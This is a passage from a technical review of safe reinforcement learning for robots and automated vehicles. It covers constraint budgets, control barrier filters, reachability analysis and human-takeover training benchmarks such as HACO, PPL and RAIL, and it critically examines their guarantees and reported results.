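J is the expected return, O means "at most proportional to", and ε is the error that remains after training. δ_pref measures how far the assumed preferences differ from those the human would have in the predicted states, and it grows with L. δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits on its own, and it shrinks as L increases. The bound holds for small β. It does not give the best L, which Cai and colleagues chose by experiment. In driving, they used 4 of the 10 predicted steps.

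The method depends on the prediction being roughly right. Cai and colleagues used either the simulator itself or a simple model of car motion that assumes all other road users stand still. That assumption may be adequate for parked cars over less than half a second, but if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path, both the displayed path and the comparisons derived from it would be misleading.

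## What mathematics guarantees about constraints and safety filters

The theorems behind takeover learning bound a policy's average performance, so they don't rule out any particular collision. Constraints and safety filters are meant to provide stronger guarantees, but those guarantees are proved for a model of the machine.

### A limit on the average

The usual way to write safety into the learning problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. The designers give each harmful event a cost, separate from the reward, and set a budget d:

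maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the return and C is the total cost of an episode. If each collision costs 1, then d = 0.1 allows an average of 0.1 collisions per episode. A robot that hits something on every tenth delivery satisfies this limit, even if the other nine deliveries were through empty corridors and it hit a person on the only delivery where people were present. At fifty deliveries a day, the robot could have five collisions a day and still satisfy the limit.

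Many designers solve such problems with a *Lagrangian* method, which *Turning Safety into Competence* describes as an adaptive penalty. It merges the two quantities into one:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Training then alternates between the policy and λ. The policy learns to increase the whole expression, in which each collision now costs λ. After that, λ changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))

where C̄ is the average cost of recent episodes and η is a step size. With d = 0.1 and η = 10, a recent average of 0.3 collisions raises λ by 2, and an average of 0.05 lowers it by 0.5. The designers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. But λ only rises after the robot has exceeded its budget, so the method needs collisions in order to work, and the limit holds at best once training has settled down.

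Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is instead designed to keep the policy within the budget at every update, though only approximately. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares it with a standard learner whose episodes end at a violation. After the same number of training steps with a simulated car, CPO had accumulated more violations than the standard learner on one task and fewer on the other.

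Setting d to zero requires the probability of a collision to be zero, because costs are never negative. In Lagrangian training, however, λ can never fall when d is zero, and no number of collision-free episodes proves that the true average cost is zero. The average also depends on who else is in the corridor. *Turning Safety into Competence*, which trains robots to compete against each other, points out that a policy can meet its budget against its training opponents and exceed it against a new one.

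### How much room a robot needs

A robot that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed during that time is v/2. It therefore needs

v²/(2a)

metres. At 2 m/s, with brakes that take off 2 m/s every second, the corridor robot needs 1 metre. If 0.35 seconds pass between the moment a sensor registers the wall and the moment the brakes bite, the robot covers another 0.7 metres at full speed and needs 1.7 metres in all. Doubling the speed doubles the part due to delay and quadruples the part due to braking, so at 4 m/s the robot needs 5.4 metres.

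The robot needs more distance to avoid moving obstacles. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers about 2 metres in the 1.35 seconds that the robot takes to react and stop, which brings the total distance needed to about 3.7 metres.

A simple collision check detects no problem when the robot is 90 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, because the robot is not touching anything, but by then it can only avoid a collision by steering away.

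### How a barrier changes an action

A *control barrier function* is a function h of the state that is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it isn't. The filter allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

When the robot has plenty of clearance, h is allowed to fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and at h = 0, h is not allowed to fall. If the robot starts with h ≥ 0 and obeys this rule at every instant, h never becomes negative. The function counts as a barrier function only if the robot always has an available action that satisfies the rule.

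Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, work this out for a robot whose velocity a controller can set directly. There h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. The smallest correction that satisfies the rule has a short formula:

v_safe = v + max(0, −αh − n·v) n

Here v is the velocity the policy proposes and n is an arrow of length 1 pointing directly away from the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is a wall 1.5 metres ahead, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes 2 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s sideways. Then n·v is −2 and −αh is −1.5, so the filter reduces the forward speed to 1.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy had proposed 1 m/s forwards, the filter would have changed nothing.

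No physical robot can change its velocity instantly, and the guarantee can fail if this is ignored. With α = 3, the same rule allows 2 m/s until the wall is 67 centimetres away. The robot needs a metre to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s, even though the filter allowed every action until the collision was unavoidable.

The remedy is to put the stopping distance into the barrier. With D for the distance to the wall, and leaving out the delay for now,

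h = D − v²/(2a)

The action is now an acceleration u, and for a moving robot the rule works out as

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

For a robot at 2 m/s with α = 1, this permits an acceleration of up to 1 m/s² at four metres from the wall and none at three. At two metres the robot must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at one metre it must brake at the full 2 m/s². If the policy outputs a positive acceleration at two metres, the filter replaces it with braking at 1 m/s².

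### Working out which states are already lost

The formula for h was easy to find because the robot was driving straight at a wall. With steering, several obstacles and a heavy load, nobody can write it down by inspection, but it can be calculated using *reachability analysis*. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the result as a value function whose sign separates states in which a collision can be avoided from those in which it can't, under the assumed models. For the robot and the wall, this value is the smallest clearance that remains if the robot brakes as hard as it can, which is again D − v²/(2a).

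*Shields* apply similar reasoning to a simplified world with a finite number of states. For example, a designer could divide the corridor into squares and the robot's speed into bands, then mark every combination in which the robot is touching something. The designer would then mark every combination from which each available action might lead to a marked one, and repeat this until there are no new combinations to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked combination. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* distinguishes shields from filters that operate directly on continuous states. A shield's guarantee applies to the real robot only if the squares and bands account for everything the robot can do.

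The same paper says exact calculation with the standard method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, whereas its simulated car had more than forty observations. Neural networks can approximate the value function for larger problems, but they may mark a state as safe when a collision can no longer be avoided. Derajić reduces this risk by having the network learn only a non-negative correction to subtract from the measured distance. The network then cannot classify a position inside a known obstacle as safe, but it can still underestimate stopping distance, for example by estimating 80 centimetres when the robot needs a metre.

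A filter can use less computation by checking only one escape manoeuvre. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot with a laser scanner. Ten times a second, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop now. It checks 20 moments in the next four seconds against 120 laser readings, and merges the resulting 2,400 clearance conditions with a few others into one barrier. The merging uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive result means that every condition holds. If the escape works from the current state, the robot can try the policy's action for another moment. The robot may be more cautious than necessary because the filter ignores escapes by swerving.

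### Where the physical robot departs from the model

Suppose a filter assumes perfect sensing, no delay and braking at 2 m/s², and cuts in at the last possible moment, one metre from the wall at 2 m/s. The equation for constant braking gives the speed at which the robot hits the wall if one of these assumptions is wrong:

| Error | Room left when braking starts | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
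| None | 1 m | 0 |
| Sensor overestimates the distance by 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.9 m/s |
| Brakes deliver 1 m/s² on a wet floor | 1 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.35 s late | 0.3 m | 1.7 m/s |
| All three together | 0.1 m | 1.9 m/s |

Designers can allow for known errors by adding vτ to the stopping distance for a delay of τ seconds, assuming weaker brakes, and subtracting a margin from every measured distance. The theorem then holds again if the true errors stay within those allowances, but no margin is large enough to cover a glass door that the scanner doesn't detect.

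Cinun and Hu list what their theorem leaves out. It assumes continuous control, but the real filter updates every 0.1 seconds, during which the robot can travel 20 centimetres. It covers the escape only at the 20 sampled moments, and it does not cover hidden or moving obstacles, arbitrary scanner noise, or a body that fails to follow its commands. The last omission could matter a great deal, because the model describes the commanded speed and assumes that the body keeps up. With the published settings, the model stops the robot from 2 m/s within 25 centimetres, with an initial deceleration of 16 m/s². That is more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and feet on an ordinary floor would probably slip long before reaching it. An additional margin of 60 centimetres at the end of the manoeuvre may absorb part of the difference between the commanded and actual motion.

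The effect of updating in steps is easier to bound. Yang and colleagues proved that for their simple robot, h can drop below its ideal lower limit only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds typical in simulation.

Random disturbances such as gusts or slipping wheels change the kind of guarantee on offer. If a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, no filter can exclude a collision, and all that remains is a bound on its probability over a limited time. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restate and extend such a bound. If h does not fall on average from one step to the next, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

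(ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) · e^λ, with λ = h₀/δ and ξ² = Kσ²/δ²

In this formula λ, which earlier stood for a penalty, depends on h₀, the initial clearance, and δ, the furthest that h can land below its expected value in a single step. σ is the standard deviation of h per step. With an initial clearance of 1 metre, σ = 2 centimetres and δ = 10 centimetres, the bound is about 0.05% for 100 steps (ten seconds) and about 31% for 1,000 steps. Kaypak and colleagues' extension allows occasional drops larger than δ if their probability is known. In their method, the robot learns both the barrier and the model of its own motion, so the bound's reliability depends on how accurate both are.

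### The supervisor as a filter

An appendix by Li and colleagues contains a theorem about how safe a human supervisor makes training. It bounds V, the expected discounted number of steps that lead to an unsafe state while human and machine share control:

V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The rate ε is an upper bound on how often the human's own actions are unsafe, and κ is an upper bound on how often the human fails to stop an unsafe action by the machine. K′ measures how wide a range of actions the human tolerates.

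The proof does not fully support this formula. Its last line changes ε to ε² without explanation, while the preceding lines support only ε, which gives a larger bound. With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001 and K′ = 1, the published bound is 0.21 and the bound that follows from the proof is 10.1. The definition of κ is also a problem, because it measures the size of the set of unsafe actions that the human would overlook rather than the chance that the machine picks one. A policy that had settled on such an action could fail every time, however small the set.

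Both problems disappear if κ stands for the chance, at any step, that the machine proposes an unsafe action and the human lets it through. Then each step is unsafe with a probability of at most ε + κ, and adding up the steps gives

V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ)

This is 0.2 in the example, which makes the requirement look easier to meet than it is, because discounting with γ = 0.99 gives most of the weight to the next ten seconds or so. Over an hour at ten steps a second, values of one in a thousand for both ε and κ allow up to 72 unsafe steps. To guarantee fewer than one per hour, ε + κ would have to be below about 1 in 36,000.

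The theorem also assumes that both rates hold in every state, so the supervisor must be as reliable in the third hour as in the first minute. It also requires that the human always has a safe action available. At 90 centimetres from the wall and 2 m/s there is none, so ε is 1 for anyone who takes over there, however well they drive. The supervisor has to act while a collision can still be avoided, and their reaction time uses up distance just as a delay in the brakes does. The bound covers safety only during training, not after deployment.

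### Keeping the filter or training without it

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether a filter should stay on the robot after training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* provides the theoretical case for keeping the safety filter. The paper defines a *perfect* filter as one that always returns a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. An action is safe if it cannot take the robot into a state where a safety violation can no longer be avoided. If the filter is perfect, the robot starts in a safe state and the world's rules stay the same, three guarantees follow. The robot stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. The best policy in the filtered world, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy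 that never breaks the safety limit, because a perfect filter doesn't rule out any safe policy.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not show how to build one. In the accompanying simulations, a filter that used a learned value function let some violations through, though fewer than either method without a filter. A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. This filter had an advantage because it ran inside a simulator, where predictions can match the world exactly.

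*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the argument to two competing robots. If their filters are perfect and both robots have found their best safe strategy, neither can gain by switching to another safe one. An action counts as safe only if it remains safe whatever the opponent does. In a narrow corridor with a person who might step anywhere, standing still could be a delivery robot's only safe action.

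Yang and colleagues argue for removing the filter after training. Their target is a humanoid robot, whose estimates of its own position are noisy and whose computer has little time to spare. They filter the actions in simulation and add a reward term that penalises the policy for needing correction. Their test with a simple simulated robot, over 1,000 random layouts, shows what each part contributes:

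| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Like the drone policy of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the policy trained with only a filter performed very poorly once the filter was removed, even worse than a policy trained without any protection. The reward term prevents most of this drop, and works nearly as well without a filter in training. Success rates were 92.7% with the training filter and 91.9% without it, a difference within chance for 1,000 layouts. Under random disturbances to the robot's motion, the rates were 91.7% and 87.6%, so the filter seemed to help there. It also prevented violations during training. Removing the filter from the best policy still raised the share of unsuccessful runs from 1%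 to about 7%.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use no filter at any stage. They simulate small automated vehicles at an intersection, where each vehicle's safe actions depend on what the others do and a filter would have to solve for all of them together. They use the barrier rule only to calculate a penalty, which grows with the size of the violation. The best resulting policy scored 8.5 over a minute of traffic, compared with 7.7 and 4.5 for the best policies trained with penalties based on time to collision and on distance. The score adds a point for each vehicle that gets through, subtracts one for each collision, and includes a deduction for rough driving, so the number of collisions can't be determined from it. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected each policy. The result was 1.3% on their scale for the policy trained with the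 barrier penalty, compared with 1.9% and 10.0% for the other two.

Where researchers have tested the same policy with and without its filter, the filter has helped. Cinun and Hu's policy failed in 0.3% of simulated runs on its training layouts with the filter and in 4.9% without it. The objection that filters are too slow is also becoming weaker. Their filter takes 2.5 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card, compared with 31 milliseconds for solving for all the conditions directly, though a robot's own computer would be slower. Noise is a stronger objection, because a filter that receives a wrong distance makes a wrong correction, whereas a policy can learn from noisy data to keep further away. That is a reason to train the policy well, but it isn't much of a reason to remove the filter unless its mistakes cause more harm than the filter prevents. Without the filter, the theorems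 no longer apply to the robot, and the evidence for its safety is the number of successful tests.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) also warn, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, against the reverse combination, in which designers add a filter only at deployment. The filter's corrections then take the robot into situations that did not occur in training.

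### Safe but stuck

Suppose the destination is directly behind a wide crate. The policy steers straight towards the destination, and the filter removes the forward part of each command, which leaves no motion at all. The robot stands in front of the crate indefinitely without breaking any safety rule. A small push to one side doesn't help, because heading for the destination brings the robot back towards the middle of the crate. If the obstacle were a round pillar, the same push would send the robot around it.

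Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, call such resting points undesired equilibria. They explain that a filter can create them even if the original controller would reach its destination from anywhere. The filter can also make the robot circle forever or drift away without limit. An obstacle that leaves a hole in the safe area makes at least one undesired equilibrium unavoidable. At best, there is only one, and the slightest disturbance dislodges the robot from it.

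They fix this by adjusting the controller and the filter together. They simulate the filtered robot from many starting points, measure how far it ends up from its destination, and change both to reduce that distance, while ensuring that the controller would remain stable without the filter. In numerical examples this removed resting points that had trapped the robot. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which excludes neural networks and most steering.

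A learned policy can get into a similar state when it keeps proposing an unsafe action that the filter overrides each time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* mentions the resulting oscillation as a known problem for policies trained without regard to the filter. Collision counts don't measure this behavior, and a robot that stops may be harmless in a corridor but would be dangerous on a level crossing.

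### Filters in unfamiliar surroundings

Cinun and Hu's complete system failed at different rates in three new simulated layouts, although its filter checks laser readings against the laws of motion and should work in any building because it doesn't depend on a particular floor plan. All three layouts had stationary obstacles. The robot collided, fell or touched the outer wall in 1.2% of runs in the most familiar layout, 11.4% in one with narrower passages, and 38.6% in one with new shapes and tighter gaps. On a physical robot, the system reached its goal in 45 of 60 trials.

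The theorem would exclude collisions if its assumptions held, so some assumption must have failed in many of these runs, unless nearly all the failures were falls. The policy behind the filter also had a large effect. In one comparison, Cinun and Hu kept the same filter but trained the policy without exact information about how a change in its proposed action would change the filtered action. In the hardest layout, the failure rate rose from 38.6% to 93.8%. In practice, a filter does not make a badly trained policy safe, even though the theory separates safety from performance.

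Ju and colleagues study failures that develop too slowly for an ordinary barrier to catch. A walking robot may scuff a foot and fall several steps later, although no single action looked dangerous. They train several networks to predict whether the robot will still be upright after a fixed number of steps, give more weight to those that predict lower safety, and correct the action if the predicted safety drops too far. To prevent the kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong, they store examples of falls separately and keep replaying them. In simulation, the filter reduced falls under pushes, noisy actions and rough ground. Predicting further ahead caught more of the slow failures, but it made the networks harder to train and their predictions sometimes too cautious in new conditions.

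Penalising the policy for needing correction can also increase failures in layouts it was not trained on. When Cinun and Hu removed this penalty, the failure rate dropped in all three new layouts, falling from 38.6% to 20.6% in the hardest one. But the robot ran out of time in 3 to 4% of runs, which had not happened with the penalty.

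## Simulator experiments on learning from takeovers

Learning from takeovers depends on the supervisor as much as a safety filter depends on its model. Most experiments use driving simulators, where a late takeover hurts nobody and researchers can count every collision. The usual reference point is Li and colleagues' 2022 experiment with their method HACO, and several later studies repeat its benchmark.

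### The HACO benchmark

Li and colleagues used MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles roads from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. They generated 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, and placed traffic, cones and warning triangles in them. The policy received the car's speed and heading, directions to the destination, and 240 distance measurements to nearby vehicles. One person sat at a steering wheel with pedals and pressed a paddle to take over. Each collision with a vehicle or an obstacle counted as one safety violation. The main experiment had three training runs of about 50 minutes each.

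For comparison, Li and colleagues trained several learners without a supervisor. Some used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with either a fixed or a Lagrangian penalty for collisions.

| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test violations per episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
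| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 3.39 | 64% |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| CPO | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 3.41 | 69% |

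HACO had 92 times fewer training violations than SAC with a fixed penalty, but only 2.8 times fewer per step, so most of the reduction came from training for fewer steps. Learning quickly is an advantage because every training step risks a crash, but it is weak evidence of how well the supervisor prevented collisions at each step.

SAC's average rate probably makes its early training look safer than it was. SAC collected 10,000 steps before it started learning, and an untrained policy is likely to crash more often than a trained one. Over the first 30,000 steps, HACO's advantage was probably larger than 2.8 to 1, but it is hard to guess by how much because a car that leaves the road almost at once may not hit anything.

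HG-DAgger and IWR each used 50,000 steps, of which 30,000 were recordings of a person driving. If all their violations occurred in the other 20,000 steps, the rates over those steps were 1.9 per 1,000 for HG-DAgger and 3.9 for IWR. Both are higher than HACO's rate, although HG-DAgger seems to have the lowest rate in the table.

HACO's collision rate would be unacceptable on a road. It had 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person's hands on the wheel throughout. That is 36 times a rate of one violation per hour.

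### What the finished policy can do

With no supervisor present, HACO's policy was about as safe as the two SAC policies. The human expert averaged 0.16 violations per episode, about a fifth of HACO's figure. In this benchmark, HACO was safer during training and needed less data than the best unsupervised learners, but it was no safer in deployment. High success rates don't show that a policy is safe, because a car that hits a cone and then reaches its destination still counts as successful.

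Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's policy drives too cautiously. It tends to go slowly and yield often at intersections, which they attribute to the supervisor's habit of slowing down to get the car out of trouble. HACO's car had as many collisions as SAC's, which is a little disappointing because one would expect a slower car to have fewer.

A second experiment looks more favourable. In CARLA, an urban driving simulator, HACO trained for about ten minutes (8,000 steps) in one virtual town, while PPO trained for 500,000 steps. In a different town, both policies reached their destination in 35% of episodes, but HACO averaged 11.8 violations per episode and PPO 80.8. This suggests a benefit in deployment, but PPO was a weak baseline. In MetaDrive, the PPO policy with a fixed penalty had more than four times as many test violations as its SAC counterpart. Li and colleagues did not run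 SAC in CARLA, so the difference there may come from the algorithm rather than the supervisor.

### How the supervisor takes over

HACO's success depended heavily on the details of supervision. When the supervisor took over less often and kept control for longer each time, test success fell from 83% to 40%. Li and colleagues also replaced the cosine cost of a takeover with a flat cost of 1, and the resulting policy never moved from its starting point. It still averaged 0.42 violations per episode, presumably because other vehicles ran into it. This was the lowest figure for any trained policy in their MetaDrive experiments, so collision counts can be misleading unless reported with how far the car drove.

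The policy trained without a penalty for takeovers, which steered toward the edge of the road, averaged 1.07 violations. Because human time was limited, Li and colleagues ran some of these variants only once. The differences in success are large enough to be convincing, unlike the differences in violations.

### People and programs as supervisors

Supervising dozens of training runs is slow, so many researchers replace the human supervisor with a program called a *simulated expert*. Cai and colleagues tested their method, Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), with both people and a simulated expert on the same MetaDrive task, so readers can see what the substitution changes.

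The human participants were five university students with driving licences and video game experience. They first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. The simulated expert was a neural network that took over for one second whenever the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. Training lasted 10,000 steps, except for PPL with the simulated expert, which needed only 6,000.

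| Method | Test success, people | Test success, simulated expert | Takeover rate, people | Takeover rate, simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| PVP | 46% | 56% | 49% | 25% |
| IWR | 23% | 33% | 52% | 27% |
| HACO | 11% | 36% | 63% | 26% |
| EIL | 1% | 11% | 69% | 39% |
| Copying 20,000 recorded steps | 0% | 12% | – | – |

Every method did better with the simulated expert, and the takeover rate was lower, in most cases by about half. Only IWR and HACO traded places in the ranking of the five takeover methods. A simulated expert therefore seems adequate for choosing between methods, but it overstates how well they will work with people, and for HACO it overstated success by a factor of three.

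Driving alone, the people reached the destination in 95% of episodes and the network in 83%, so the network's advantage as a teacher did not come from being the better driver. The timing of takeovers cannot explain the whole advantage either, because copying recorded driving involves no takeovers and also worked better with the network's recordings. The network is probably easier to imitate, because it chooses its actions from the same numbers that the learner receives and always drives in the same style. Cai and colleagues asked their participants to put safety first and then to guide the car towards their own driving preferences, which may have made the human examples less consistent.

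A simulated expert also has to be trained. Cai and colleagues trained theirs with Lagrangian PPO for 20 million steps. If it crashed at the rate of the Lagrangian PPO learner in the HACO benchmark, it had about 230,000 collisions, though the true number may be much lower because the rate should fall as a policy improves. But anyone who needs such an expert to train a physical car safely has to do the dangerous learning elsewhere first.

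HACO's 11% success rate with people is consistent with its earlier 83%, because training in the 11% experiment lasted only a third as long and takeovers came in one-second blocks. PPL's lead is good evidence that it learns quickly, but not that it would stay ahead after longer training.

Much of that lead seems to come from the comparisons that PPL makes in predicted states. With the simulated expert and 10,000 steps, the full method reached 81% success, a version that only imitated the expert's driving reached 42%, and a version that only learned from the comparisons reached 4%, so the method needs both imitation and comparisons. Replacing the simulator's exact predictions with the simple model of car motion lowered success from 81% to 78%. PPL also stayed ahead of the other methods when Cai and colleagues added noise of up to a quarter of the predicted state's size. All these tests used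 the simulated expert, so they do not show how much the predicted path on the screen helped people.

Cai and colleagues plotted the safety cost during training, but for the finished policies they reported only success rates, returns and distances completed. Without collision counts, a 76% success rate is weak evidence of PPL's safety in deployment. They also note that their method assumes an expert who always knows and demonstrates the best correction.

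The timing of a takeover can matter a great deal. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an automatic expert supervises a driving policy in CARLA and takes over when it predicts danger. The experimenters delayed some takeovers for which the expert had found a way out. A delay of 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than usual brought no clear improvement. A person who noticed the danger at the same moment as the program would usually need more than 0.3 seconds to respond, so training probably looks safer with an instant expert than with a human one.

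### Later versions of the benchmark

*HAIM-DRL* repeated the HACO benchmark in 2024, again with three runs and a human supervisor, who had seven years' driving experience. The method adds a penalty for actions that disturb the vehicles behind. It showed no clear gain in safety, with 29.8 training violations and a test success rate of 85%, compared with 30.1 and 83% when the same researchers ran HACO. The supervisor drove for 7,759 of 30,000 steps, about 7% fewer than with HACO.

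The penalty seemed to make the car easier to follow. In one sample episode, HACO's car stopped abruptly three times, while the *HAIM-DRL* car stopped once, to yield at a roundabout. Collision counts don't include abrupt stops, although hard braking injured the bus passengers in Tallinn. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures disagree. The main results give *HAIM-DRL*'s rate of disturbing actions as 0.0023, but the ablation results give 0.023. The paper describes the training curves as about 0.02 for *HAIM-DRL* and 0.04 for HACO, which fits the larger number.

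*HAIM-DRL* also reports nearly identical results for the three changes to supervision that Li and colleagues had tried. For rarer takeovers, both papers report a success rate of 39.7%. Such close agreement between single runs with human supervisors is surprising, and it would be unwise to treat the repetition as independent confirmation.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a supervisor with an automatic filter. Their system, RAIL, calculates a risk score from three warning signs, each between 0 and 1:

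risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3c)(1 − 0.4t)(1 − 0.3u)

Here c grows when the car's actual path curves differently from the planned one, t grows as a collision gets closer in time, and u grows when the laser scanner's readings look unusual. When the risk exceeds 0.3, RAIL blends the policy's action with a correction such as extra braking or a speed limit. A t of 0.8 is enough to trigger this. Wasif and colleagues do not say whether the supervisor in their experiments was a person or a program, so readers cannot judge whether RAIL's results would hold with human reaction times.

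RAIL had 29.1 training violations, 0.75 test violations per episode and a success rate of 85%, compared with 29.8, 0.76 and 85% for *HAIM-DRL*. The number of training violations typically varied by about 11 between runs. RAIL therefore shows no measurable advantage over *HAIM-DRL* in ordinary driving.

Even this comparison is shaky. Wasif and colleagues state that they trained every method under the same conditions, but their average results for the older methods are identical to those in *HAIM-DRL*, even though RAIL's scanner has 72 beams and the earlier one had 240. They evidently reused the published numbers. The two papers also count violations differently. *HAIM-DRL* counts only collisions with vehicles and obstacles, while Wasif and colleagues also count lane departures. They describe an episode as ending at the first collision and then counting as a failure, so an 85% success rate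 allows at most 0.15 collisions per episode. At least 0.60 of the 0.75 violations would therefore have to be lane departures.

RAIL did better than *HAIM-DRL* and HACO when an attacker interfered with the car. In one test, the attacker pushed the steering or acceleration off by up to half its full range for five seconds at a time. RAIL reached the destination in 68% of episodes, *HAIM-DRL* in 62% and HACO in 58%. The attack made the car crash or leave the road in 34%, 65% and 75% of attacked episodes respectively. In another test, the attacker made the scanner detect an obstacle that wasn't there, and these failure rates were 11%, 20% and 29%. The supervisor was present in both tests, and with RAIL, takeovers occurred in 37% of episodes in the first and 3% in the second. The results therefore show how well the policy, filter and supervisor work together, but do not establish how RAIL would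 cope alone.

The filter contributed a good deal to RAIL's results. Without the time-to-collision signal, success fell from 85% to 67% and violations rose from 0.75 to 1.02 per episode. As with HACO, slower driving was not necessarily better. When Wasif and colleagues removed the penalty for relying on the filter, violations fell slightly, to 0.72, but average speed dropped from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and success fell to 74%.

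Test results from MetaDrive also depend on whether the test scenes are new to the policy. The simulator generates each scene from a number called a seed. According to *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), it selects a scene by dividing the seed by the number of available scenes, 100 by default, and taking the remainder. Seeds 10,000 to 10,019, which the researchers had reserved for testing, therefore produced scenes 0 to 19, and the policy had already trained on those. With this error, a standard constrained learner and the paper's own method seemed equally safe. After the researchers raised the number of scenes to 10,000, their method came out ahead. Their explanation must be incomplete, because dividing these seeds by 10,000 leaves the same remainders. Nothing indicates that Li and colleagues made this mistake, but anyone comparing MetaDrive studies would need to check how each one separated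 training scenes from test scenes.

### Takeovers on a schedule

In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025), people took over steering a simulated car on a fixed schedule rather than in response to danger, every 20,000 training steps and at most five times. The experiments used AirSim, a simulator for cars and drones. The car drove at 32 to 40 km/h and could not brake, and the policy controlled only the steering. The policy's value function combined the values of the human's and the machine's actions, with a weight on the human's that started at 1 and fell gradually to 0.

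An episode succeeded when the total reward passed 1,000 and failed when the car crashed. On the residential roads used for training, the policy averaged 859, compared with 762 for the same learner without human help. On an unfamiliar coastal road, the averages were 235 and 78. The human steering clearly helped, though the experiments with people used only two random seeds. An average of 235 means that at most about a quarter of the coastal episodes succeeded and the rest ended in a collision, unless some failed episodes had negative totals. With the human weight fixed at one half, the policy averaged 695 on the residential roads, which was worse than with no human help, and 82 on the coastal road, which was hardly better.

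Sygkounas and colleagues also tested whether the human's actions were better than what the car would have done alone. They trained one network to predict the next camera image and reward, and another to predict crashes, then used both to simulate the next four steps without the human. The predictions agreed with the human's choice in 94% of cases. This comparison is useful for any takeover because nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without the human's intervention. However, four steps are too few to settle the question, and the crash predictor's accuracy fell from 93% on the residential roads to 83% on the coastal one.

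### Demonstrations before takeovers

The order of demonstrations and takeovers can matter as much as the amount of human help. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) asked four people to train a simulated drone, also in AirSim, to land on a small platform on top of a vehicle. They compared training from complete demonstrations, from takeovers, and from a combination, with demonstrations in the first half of the episodes and takeovers allowed in the second. All three methods simply trained the drone to copy the human's actions.

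After 20 episodes, the combination of demonstrations and takeovers landed successfully in 90% of test flights, compared with 76% for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the rates were 75% and 54%. Takeovers alone did worst at both stages, because the supervisor has little to correct in a policy that starts with random behaviour. The combination also needed about 38% less human data after 20 episodes and 32% less on average over all training lengths. It used 1,575 human steps, which is two and a half minutes of flying.

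The exact percentages are uncertain with only four people, but the explanation is plausible. Demonstrations mostly follow stable flight paths, and takeovers add examples from situations where the copied policy goes wrong. Li and colleagues found something similar in MetaDrive. HG-DAgger and IWR could not learn basic driving from 10,000 or 20,000 recorded steps and needed 30,000 before takeovers could begin, while HACO started without any recordings.

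Goecks and colleagues also trained a drone with PPO and no human help. It failed to learn the task in 1,000 episodes when it controlled all four of its movements, but it landed every time after about 500 episodes when the experimenters fixed its heading and rate of descent. They measured only whether the drone landed within half a metre of the platform's centre, so a hard crash and a gentle landing just outside that circle counted equally as failures.

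## Experiments on supervisors, human and automatic

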